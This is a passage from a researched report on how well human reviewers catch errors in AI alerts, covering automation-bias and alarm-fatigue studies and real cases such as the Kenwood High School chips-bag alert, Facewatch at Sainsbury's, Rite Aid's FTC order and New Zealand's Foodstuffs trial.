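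This was a clear improvement, but anyone who accepted every answer from the aid would have scored 92.3%. Participants overruled many of its correct answers and abandoned their own correct judgements when it was wrong. When the aid was wrong about a pair, people who had been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for people who had felt certain. The pictures disappeared before the aid's answer appeared, so participants could not check them again. A reviewer who can still see the images might do better.

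People can make mistakes even with help from a perfect aid. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), 110 Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces with help from a real algorithm that got every pair right. Nobody reached 100%, although the participants knew the algorithm had scored over 99.9% in earlier tests. How far people followed the algorithm was also unrelated to their general trust in AI, as measured by a questionnaire, so an employer couldn't pick good reviewers by asking applicants how they feel about AI.

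### Which false matches reach the reviewer

A strict threshold removes the easy false matches and leaves reviewers with the lookalikes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people whom one of the algorithms had scored as similar, and three pairs that showed the same person. The volunteers didn't see any verdict, so the study tested their ability rather than over-reliance.

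At the loosest settings, where the algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest settings, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they accepted 21%. Strict settings still let fewer false matches through overall. The algorithm produces about a hundredth as many, and reviewers accept about two and a half times the share, so roughly one-fortieth as many get past both. But a site that tightens its threshold can't assume that its reviewers will still catch the same share of false matches.

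The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. If they had been confirming alerts, they would have cancelled a third of the correct ones. The armed-response example in the previous section assumed a reviewer who cancels 90% of false alerts and only 5% of true ones. With 79% and 33% instead, the review prevents less harm (about 7.2, down from 8.2) and adds more (about 6.1, up from 1.4), so it would barely be worth having.

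That calculation is pessimistic because Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs in each range and counted "I am not sure" as "different". But their photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, as images from shop cameras rarely are.

Algorithms of similar accuracy also differed in how well people could catch their errors. At the strict settings, volunteers accepted nearly twice the share of false matches from one of the four products as from another. A buyer who compares only the vendors' accuracy figures would miss this difference.

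### Pathologists who had already given an answer

Experts make these errors in their own field too, though the size of the effect is harder to determine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was a working detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many others.

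The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical cut-off (25% tumour cells) moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% is a share of all the AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the cut-off in a quarter of cases, experts would have followed it into error in about 28% of those. The 7% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. It may also overstate the AI's effect, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and some of the experts might have crossed the cut-off without any AI.

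Rosbach and colleagues also measured *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown. If *I* is the expert's first estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* the final one, the weight given to the advice is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In the statistical model fitted to all the estimates, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. This can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is often a good strategy, but it becomes a problem when the AI is badly wrong and the expert still moves halfway towards it.

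A similarity score on a guard's screen is also a number, so it could plausibly act as an anchor. But the way a system presents its confidence can also help. In the London experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to answer "match" than people who saw a graded score.

### Professionals who were supposed to correct the software

Human oversight is also meant to catch unfair advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed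 in an earlier task, or how much money that applicant had paid back.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The generic models were correct about 91% of the time and the fair ones 84.5%, when tested on the same people whose data was used to train them. The professionals knew which kind of AI they had, and the researchers had warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

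Participants followed advice from the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

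The experiment's figures don't support a claim of over-reliance. According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. Choosing between the two applicants by coin flip would have matched the advice about half the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's unit for policy experiments, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The professionals seem to have failed as a safeguard mainly because they were biased themselves and had no strong reason to correct the software's biases.

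In another experiment, people imitated the AI much more. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 Americans in a University of Washington study screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI advice, and that their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias even when it was moderate. The study differed from the European experiment in its participants, the kind of bias and the way the advice appeared, so it isn't clear which of these produced the different result. Both outcomes are bad for a shop watchlist, because guards who copy the software pass on its errors, while those who ignore it may act on their own prejudices when deciding whom to stop.

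### Crying wolf

Alarm fatigue has a separate and older literature. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

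This strategy, called *probability matching*, works badly for rare threats. In the million-event example, 8.7% of the alerts are true. A reviewer who responded to a random 8.7% of the alerts would act on about eight of the 95 real threats that the software had detected. A reviewer who looks at each picture can do far better, so the result depends heavily on whether reviewers still look at the pictures.

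False alarms and missed events also have different effects on people. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, responding when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, carrying on with other work while it is silent. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested both in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task and monitored a system with an automated aid that tended either to give false alarms or to miss events. The aid that missed events mainly reduced reliance, so people kept checking for themselves. The aid that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more.

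This result suggests that vendors take a risk when they favour detection and leave people to filter out the false positives. But the right threshold also depends on whether people can catch what the system misses. The students could see every gauge, whereas an unflagged gun on one of 7,000 cameras may be impossible for anyone to notice. A school might still prefer more false alarms, provided that it pays for enough reviewers to check them properly.

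### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when no alarm is involved. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff disputed the explanation in their 2007 paper, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They found that many of these misses were hasty button presses, which people would fix if they could go back. Hasty presses don't seem to explain the whole effect, however, since Wolfe and colleagues later found it in newly trained American airport screeners too.

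In face matching, too, people are more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches are rare. Papesh and Goldinger, whose results Mueller and colleagues describe, found that people missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when mismatches made up 10% of the pairs, compared with 25% when they made up half. Other researchers have found the same tendency in professionals.

The rare case can be either a real threat or a false alarm. Real guns are rare among the million-event alerts, but in the Western Australian police trial 97% of alerts were correct, so the rare case was a wrongly matched passer-by. In both cases reviewers learn the usual answer and need less and less evidence to give it. Most researchers use laboratory tests with equal numbers of right and wrong matches, which will therefore tend to make reviewers look better than they would be at work.

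### Alarms in hospitals and security centres

The best measurements of alarm fatigue on the job come from hospitals. Barbara Drew and colleagues, in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), recorded over 2.5 million monitor alarms from 461 intensive care patients in 31 days. Many were silent on-screen messages, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers checked, 88.8% were false, close to the 91% in the million-event example.

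Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly the more alarms that needed no action they had faced in the previous two hours. The researchers couldn't assign alarms at random, so a busy shift might have caused some of the delay. A slow response may also be sensible if the nurse can see through the door that the child is fine.

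Most of the evidence from *security operations centres*, where analysts watch an organisation's computer network for attacks, comes from analysts' own reports. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Many of the alarms that practitioners called false were *benign triggers*, in which the software correctly detected unusual but legitimate activity, such as an administrator's scheduled scan. This distinction is useful for account locks because a better detector won't remove benign triggers unless someone gives it information about the legitimate activity. The study doesn't measure how many real attacks the analysts dismissed.

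The best evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect also comes from real work. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft on converging paths. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

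The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens and knew the traffic, so they could judge each alert independently. Their alerts were also far more likely to be real than those of a reviewer whose alerts are 91% false. The comparison suggests that false alarms do the most harm when they are the large majority and the person has no other way of knowing what is happening. A monitoring centre that sees one blurred still from a school hundreds of miles away is closer to that situation than the school's own front desk is.

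### Both failures in one control room

An operator might handle alerts from a face-matching system, whose alerts are correct 97% of the time, and a weapon detector, whose alerts are correct 8.7% of the time. The operator would soon learn to confirm the face matches and dismiss the weapon alerts. Doing so without looking would give the right answer more than nine times in ten on both feeds, but the operator would catch no wrong matches and no guns. If the operator also stopped watching the cameras that neither system had flagged, one person would show all three failures. A manager might think that person gullible or cynical, depending on which alerts the manager sampled.

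Greater **accuracy** should reduce fatigue from false alarms, but a system that is nearly always right gives people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* concludes from work on recruitment that the best combined performance may even require a lower-quality AI, depending on the people involved. Few security managers would buy a worse detector to keep their staff attentive, and they would be right not to when an alarm can bring armed police. But the finding does imply that a software upgrade is a reason to test the reviewers again.

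**Workload** seems to worsen all three failures. Skitka's students also had to attend to a joystick, and Parasuraman and Manzey considered competing tasks a main condition for overlooking automation failures. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) write in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that mental fatigue can lead people working with images to look only at what the AI has highlighted. If the AI draws a box around a suspected gun, a tired reviewer could miss a second person with a gun at the edge of the frame. For ignored alerts, the children's hospital study suggests that recent alarms slow people down, though it can't separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of being busy.

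**Time pressure** has less consistent effects. Hua and colleagues let participants see each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. With two seconds, people changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after seeing the aid's verdict, compared with 14.8% with ten seconds. They also gained more from the aid with two seconds, because they had done worse without it. When the aid was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% in relative terms with two seconds and by 31% with ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. The aid made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

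The pathologists showed a similar pattern. A time limit didn't make them adopt wrong advice more often, but when they did adopt it, their estimates were further from the truth. Some studies that Rosbach and colleagues review found less reliance on automation under time pressure. For alerts, a deadline might also have opposite effects under prior review and under a veto window, since people running out of time tend to leave the default in place.

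Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the effect of **accountability** on professional pilots of aircraft with electronic displays, using simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They might simply have been more careful people, so the result doesn't show that an employer could produce the same behaviour by making pilots feel accountable.

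What people are accountable for probably also affects how they respond to alerts. An operator who is reprimanded for every needless police call has a reason to dismiss doubtful alerts, while one who fears missing a shooter may want to pass them all on. None of the experiments above compared the effects of these two kinds of blame. Adding a colleague doesn't necessarily reduce errors, since Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of over-reliance error as often as people working alone.

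### Participants with nothing at stake

Critics often object that such experiments mostly measure boredom. Students earning course credit and online workers paid by the task have little reason to check an automated aid carefully, whereas a guard who wrongly ejects a customer may face a lawsuit.

The survey by Ziadeh and Knoche supports this objection. Among the studies of AI-assisted analysis it collected, nine found over-reliance and four didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of over-reliance. All four studies that found no over-reliance used experts on tasks that suited them.

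The pattern is striking, but the numbers are small, and the subgroups add up to ten studies, not nine. The expert studies also differed in other ways. Many of the studies that found over-reliance asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present situation and gives them more reason to rely on an aid. The effects of expertise, motivation and task difficulty are therefore hard to separate.

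Other evidence weakens the objection. The pathologists were doing a routine part of their job, but wrong advice still led them to reverse some correct judgements. An earlier meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. The European recruiters and lenders had money at stake, but their oversight still failed to prevent discrimination, though apparently for reasons other than over-reliance.

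The objection also applies little to results about ability. Caring more won't necessarily help someone who can't tell two strangers apart. Hua and colleagues note that people who match faces for a living often do no better than novices, although specially trained facial examiners do better. A shop guard with a half-day of training presumably performs more like a novice.

It also doesn't explain away alarm fatigue, since some of the clearest evidence of that comes from nurses whose patients' lives were at stake. Experiments with students and crowd workers probably exaggerate how often a motivated expert would follow a wrong alert, but they are better evidence about which conditions make that error more likely.

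### From the laboratory to guards, dispatchers and analysts

The experiments differ from security work in ways that could make real reviewers either better or worse than the participants at catching wrong alerts. A guard can question the shopper, a dispatcher can telephone the school, and a reviewer with live video can keep watching until it is clear that the "gun" is a phone. Participants with two still photographs couldn't check in these ways, which should give real reviewers an advantage.

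Real work is harder than the experiments in other ways. Most of the face-matching volunteers finished in 10 to 30 minutes, while a night guard may work for 12 hours and see a wrong match once a month. Security images are often poor. Guards also have other duties, and usually nobody has just reminded them that the system makes mistakes.

The results apply best to work that resembles the experiments. A remote reviewer who compares a camera image with a watchlist photo does almost the same task as the volunteers in Maryland, so a site should expect similar error rates until its own tests show otherwise. The results are a weaker guide to weapon alerts, because recognising a pistol is a different skill from recognising a stranger's face. For analysts who investigate suspicious logins, the flight simulator and hospital monitor studies are only analogies. They are good reasons to look for over-reliance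 and fatigue, but their percentages shouldn't go into a staffing plan.

Field measurements could settle much of this, but few exist. The studies of nurses and air traffic controllers recorded how people responded to real alarms. None of the experiments described here did this for guards confirming live watchlist matches or dispatchers receiving weapon alerts. The New Zealand supermarket trial comes closest, because staff declined to confirm 31% of the alerts and so were not approving everything. But the trial's figures don't show how often staff were right when they confirmed an alert or when they declined to.

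Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that over-reliance is hard to prove where nobody can establish what an unbiased decision would have been. This is true of many hiring decisions but less so of security alerts, because someone can often find out whether the object was a gun or an umbrella. The harder cases are alerts that reviewers cancel and nobody follows up, and threats that never raised an alert.

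Reviewers' own accounts are not a reliable record of how they reached a decision. When the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared on their instruments. A guard who writes "compared both photos, clear match" may also be sincerely mistaken.

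## Real cases in which human review failed or worked

Most of the evidence on how guards and school staff handle real alerts comes from incidents that ended in a complaint, a lawsuit or an official inquiry. In each case below, someone was supposed to check the alert before anyone acted on it. The check failed at different points, and in one case the reviewers judged the alert correctly but armed police came anyway.

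### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert's weapon detector flagged an image of him.

Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the picture first, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system within seconds, a spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). The school system's reviewers disagreed. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools, its executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert at 7:05 and 7:06 and cancelled it.

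At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon". Officers drew their guns, handcuffed and searched Allen, and found only the bag.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation notice. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who had by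 then cleared the grounds.

Kenwood had prior review, and the school's reviewers were quick and correct. The cancellation failed because the principal had her own copy of the alert and her own line to the police, so the reviewers controlled only one of the two routes to an armed response. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent said that humans have to verify a threat before police respond, but this was true only of the official route.

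The message also lost information on its way to the patrol officers. They responded to a report of a person with a weapon, not to a software alert that three people had rejected. Ten people in the police department were on the list for the original alert, but apparently none of them connected it with the new call in time.

Sending administrators copies of the alert "for awareness" added little safety. The principal reported the alert 13 minutes after it was issued, by which time a real gunman could have done great harm. It is arguably still worth telling principals, because they are on site and might know something the central office doesn't. The school system now wants administrators with concerns to contact the head of school safety or the head of schools directly, which lets the system use what they know without creating a second route to the police.

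Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the Inspector General couldn't verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. The Inspector General recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, send them through Omnilert's app instead of by text message so that everyone sees the same format, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and police in November.

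The Inspector General also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it doesn't consider race or gender and had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. This reasoning is weak because a detector can make more errors on one group than another even if race is not an input. Testing for that requires comparing error rates between groups. Allen's grandfather separately questioned whether the principal would have called the police on white students, which no finding about the software can resolve.

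### Thousands of alerts, and a lawsuit

The Inspector General found that Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reported this as a false positive rate above 99%, which isn't quite the same, because an alert for a security officer's own gun would be correct but wouldn't require a call to the police. Even so, precision was probably far below the 8.7% in the million-event example.

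The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county has 12 false positives a day. The Kenwood principal still took this alert seriously enough to call the police, so this was not a case of alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore alerts.

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the head of school safety and police officers. No court has ruled on their allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, they allege that:

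- the alert carried a 90% confidence rating;
- the school system itself had set the software to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an alert;
- the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it;
- at least six police cars came, and officers handcuffed and searched all four students.

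CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained all four but searched only one. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that the students also allege the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Looking at it would have given a person another chance to catch the error.

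In their complaint, the students accuse the principal of overriding the cancellation, but she told the Inspector General that she hadn't noticed it. A better screen would help prevent a repeat if she overlooked the message, but a principal's authority needs a limit if she knowingly overruled three reviewers. The students want the court to bar the school system from using Omnilert until its training and protocols improve. Omnilert apologised to them and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". If the principal could still open the original alert and take a screenshot of it ten minutes later, the software did little to enforce the cancellation.

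### Wrong shopper, wrong list

Facewatch, a British company, supplies facial recognition to more than 125 retail businesses. Shop staff report people they suspect of theft or violence, Facewatch adds their photographs to a watchlist, and cameras in other shops scan for those people. Two algorithms and a human reviewer check each match before an alert reaches a shop worker's device, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's told IBTimes UK that a trained manager then reviews every match before anyone acts, so two people should review each match (*Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*).

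An innocent shopper can still end up on the pavement in three ways:

- The matcher pairs the shopper's face with a photograph of somebody else. A reviewer who compares the two pictures carefully may notice.
- The person who made the list entered an innocent customer. Both pictures then show the same person, so comparing them reveals nothing.
- The guard or manager receives a correct alert and approaches the wrong shopper. This happens after the match has passed review, so only a check at the moment of the approach can catch it.

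If the companies are right, the two known Sainsbury's cases were of the last kind. In January 2026, staff at a branch in south London surrounded Warren Rajah in an aisle and escorted him out, although another shopper had triggered the alert. Paul reports in *Sainsbury's apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket* that staff referred Rajah to Facewatch when he objected. He had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to establish that he had never been on its list. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

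An employee did compare faces before staff removed Rajah. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that collects several such cases, reports that she kept looking from her phone to Rajah and back, then nodded to her colleagues. Her mistake resembles those of the volunteers who accepted pairs of strangers as the same person, although nobody outside the companies can say how alike the two men looked.

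On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at Sainsbury's East Dulwich branch when two managers told him they couldn't serve him because of an incident earlier that week. As he left, he saw his face ringed in red on an overhead monitor. Sainsbury's and Facewatch both maintain that the software had correctly flagged someone else. The red ring is hard to reconcile with that account unless the monitor also rings the faces of people the software hasn't flagged. Outsiders would need to see the alert to settle the question.

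Sainsbury's also confirmed that alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour. A manager who opens a 40-minute-old alert may be looking for someone who has already left the store, and may pick whoever looks most similar. The companies called both cases human error, which may be accurate, but the managers didn't choose how long alerts stay on the screen. Sainsbury's switched the system off at East Dulwich for an investigation and more training, but kept its plan to expand the system from about 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas.

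Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy. That figure covers the algorithms and Facewatch's own reviewers, but not what happens after an alert reaches the shop. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026. If 0.02% of them were wrong, that is about 59 wrong alerts, or one every three days. According to the companies, the alerts in the Rajah and Arnold cases were right, so neither case would count towards that total.

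The error at B&M, a discount chain, began with the watchlist. SmarterArticles reports that on 29 April 2025 staff at a Cardiff branch told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. On that visit he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats, as the shop's own video confirmed. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch again attributed the case to human error.

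The software had recognised Long correctly. More reviewers would have compared the two photographs and rightly confirmed that they showed the same man. The EU's two-person rule for face matches would not have helped, because it also covers checking the match, not the accusation behind it. Only someone who reviewed the video of the earlier visit could have found the mistake, and that review should have happened before he was added to the list.

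Few people can make that check. SmarterArticles explains that Facewatch requires no police report for an entry and that people generally aren't told they are listed. A 2022 complaint by the campaign group Big Brother Watch said entries were shared with other shops within eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. If one employee lists someone by mistake, dozens of shops can therefore wrongly refuse that person entry, even when the match and the human review are correct. Facewatch has also been preparing to alert police directly, in an average of four seconds, when a camera matches someone to one of the most serious entries. Police officers, rather than a shop manager, could then respond to a wrong entry.

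The UK's Information Commissioner's Office told Facewatch in February 2022 that the company had breached the law in eight respects, including fairness and how long it kept data. The regulator closed its inspection in 2023 without demanding any action, satisfied that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender* reports that the regulator stressed the need for robust procedures after Rajah's removal.

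### Rite Aid's one-person check

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued it in December 2023. The details below are allegations from the FTC's complaint (2023). Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying them, and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had already ended, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*.

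Rite Aid had a form of human review before staff acted on an alert. The alert showed an employee the watchlist photo, the live picture and an instruction, which the employee was supposed to follow if they believed the match was accurate. For most watchlist entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

The employee had little information for judging a match. Many watchlist photos were blurry or badly lit, and alerts generally left out the software's confidence score. Experiments on anchoring suggest that a score can pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, but low-scoring matches were more often false, so hiding the score also hid a useful warning. Company policy called for one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely verified that employees had completed it, and none of it covered how to compare faces. Staff were supposed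 to call out the listed person's name before asking them to leave, but by July 2020 most watchlist entries had no name.

In one case the software matched a Black woman to a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before realising the mistake. The mismatch was easy to see, so either nobody looked properly or they trusted the alert over what they saw. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. When an alert's instructions were only to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

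Staff at a single store could not have spotted some of the errors. In one five-day period, one photograph triggered over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Employees in the Bronx uploaded another photograph in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. An employee in California would have seen one plausible alert at a time, but someone at head office could have mapped the alerts and seen within days that the entry was useless.

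Rite Aid could hardly have known how well its employees were reviewing alerts. They were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but left about two-thirds blank between December 2019 and July 2020. For the Bronx photograph, they recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of alerts. They marked all of those as bad matches, yet the entry stayed on the list.

The matcher, the list and the employees all failed, and the failures continued because records were missing. The FTC says that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to be harmed. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

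The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. It also sets conditions for any other biometric security system that Rite Aid uses on customers:

- Operators must train at least once a year, including on how to judge whether a match is wrong and on automation bias.
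- Rite Aid must record, for each output, whether it was inaccurate and what operators did because of it.
- It must review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any sample linked to two or more wrong outputs.
- It must test the system before use and every year afterwards, under realistic conditions that take account of what the operators do.
- It must generally notify people whom it lists or acts against, and investigate each complaint.

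The removal rule would have caught the Bronx photograph early if employees had recorded their bad matches. The order binds only Rite Aid, but it requires a record of how often the system and its operators are wrong, which Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't expressly require of deployers. The order doesn't require a second reviewer.

### Two people at Foodstuffs North Island

Of the cases here, the New Zealand supermarket trial comes closest to a success. Over seven months, two trained employees had to verify each match before anyone approached the shopper, and staff confirmed 1,208 of the 1,742 alerts. Stores did not share their watchlists, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, so a mistaken entry like Byron Long's would have stayed in one store.

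RNZ (2025), citing the Commissioner's inquiry, reports that staff nonetheless approached nine people in error, about one per 190 alerts, and asked two of them to leave. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reports that staff spoke to only about half of the people flagged, so roughly one in 100 approaches would have been wrong.

Counts of the trial's errors differ. Foodstuffs at first acknowledged one misidentification and described four more as cases in which staff established the customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ pointed out that this made five. The inquiry found nine wrong approaches. Foodstuffs' *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reported that over 98% of alerts were correct. That figure could describe the software and the two reviewers together, but not the software alone, since staff left 31% of alerts unconfirmed.

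Foodstuffs said human error led staff to approach the wrong people. Sagen cites up to 13 verification failures from the inquiry report. In some, staff broke the rule that two authorised employees must verify a match before anyone approaches the person. In others, staff discovered only afterwards that they had the wrong person, a mistake to be expected when ordinary employees compare faces. Poor watchlist photographs contributed to at least one serious misidentification, and the Commissioner said that Foodstuffs should have checked for them before the trial began.

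Unlike Rite Aid, Foodstuffs reacted while the system was running. Besides raising the match threshold, it changed its image quality rules, verification procedure and training, and had no further harmful misidentifications, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. Foodstuffs made these changes at the same time and harmful errors were already rare, so it's impossible to tell which change helped, or whether any did.

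The two-person check probably prevented many wrongful approaches. If staff had approached everyone the software flagged, up to 534 more people might have been accused, though some of the unconfirmed alerts were surely correct. For a shopper, though, the fairer comparison may be with a shop that has no facial recognition. The trial's evaluator judged that the system probably increased the number of people wrongly approached, because staff approached more people overall.

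The same evaluator, whom Foodstuffs paid, estimated that the system prevented over 100 serious incidents. This estimate is less reliable than the count of alerts because, as Sagen notes, the stores without cameras gradually stopped reporting properly, so the evaluator had to rely mostly on changes over time. If the true number is even half that, the trial prevented several serious incidents for each of the nine people known to have been wrongly approached. Many people would accept that trade-off, though those nine might disagree.

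The Commissioner found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act because of its safeguards. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) urges caution, because the software's developers lacked training data for New Zealand's population and may not have removed bias against Māori and Pacific people. The inquiry relies on human checks to correct any remaining bias. This may be difficult for reviewers, given that the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment didn't correct a biased system. The stores intend to keep using facial recognition, according to a privacy assessment by Foodstuffs North Island (2026).

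### How often review fails

Journalists, lawyers and regulators mostly picked these cases because something had gone wrong. The cases show that certain failures are possible and where they arise, but not how common they are. A reviewer who cancels a false alert about an umbrella doesn't make the news, and one who wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun does so only if somebody later gets hurt.

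The known cases give only a minimum rate of wrongful approaches per alert. SmarterArticles names three people whom shops wrongly approached between January and June 2026, when Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts. That is about one person per 100,000 alerts, but most people who leave a shop in embarrassment don't call a reporter, and some may accept the voucher and say nothing. The number of alerts that led to an approach is also unknown, so even a complete list of victims wouldn't give the share of approaches that were wrong.

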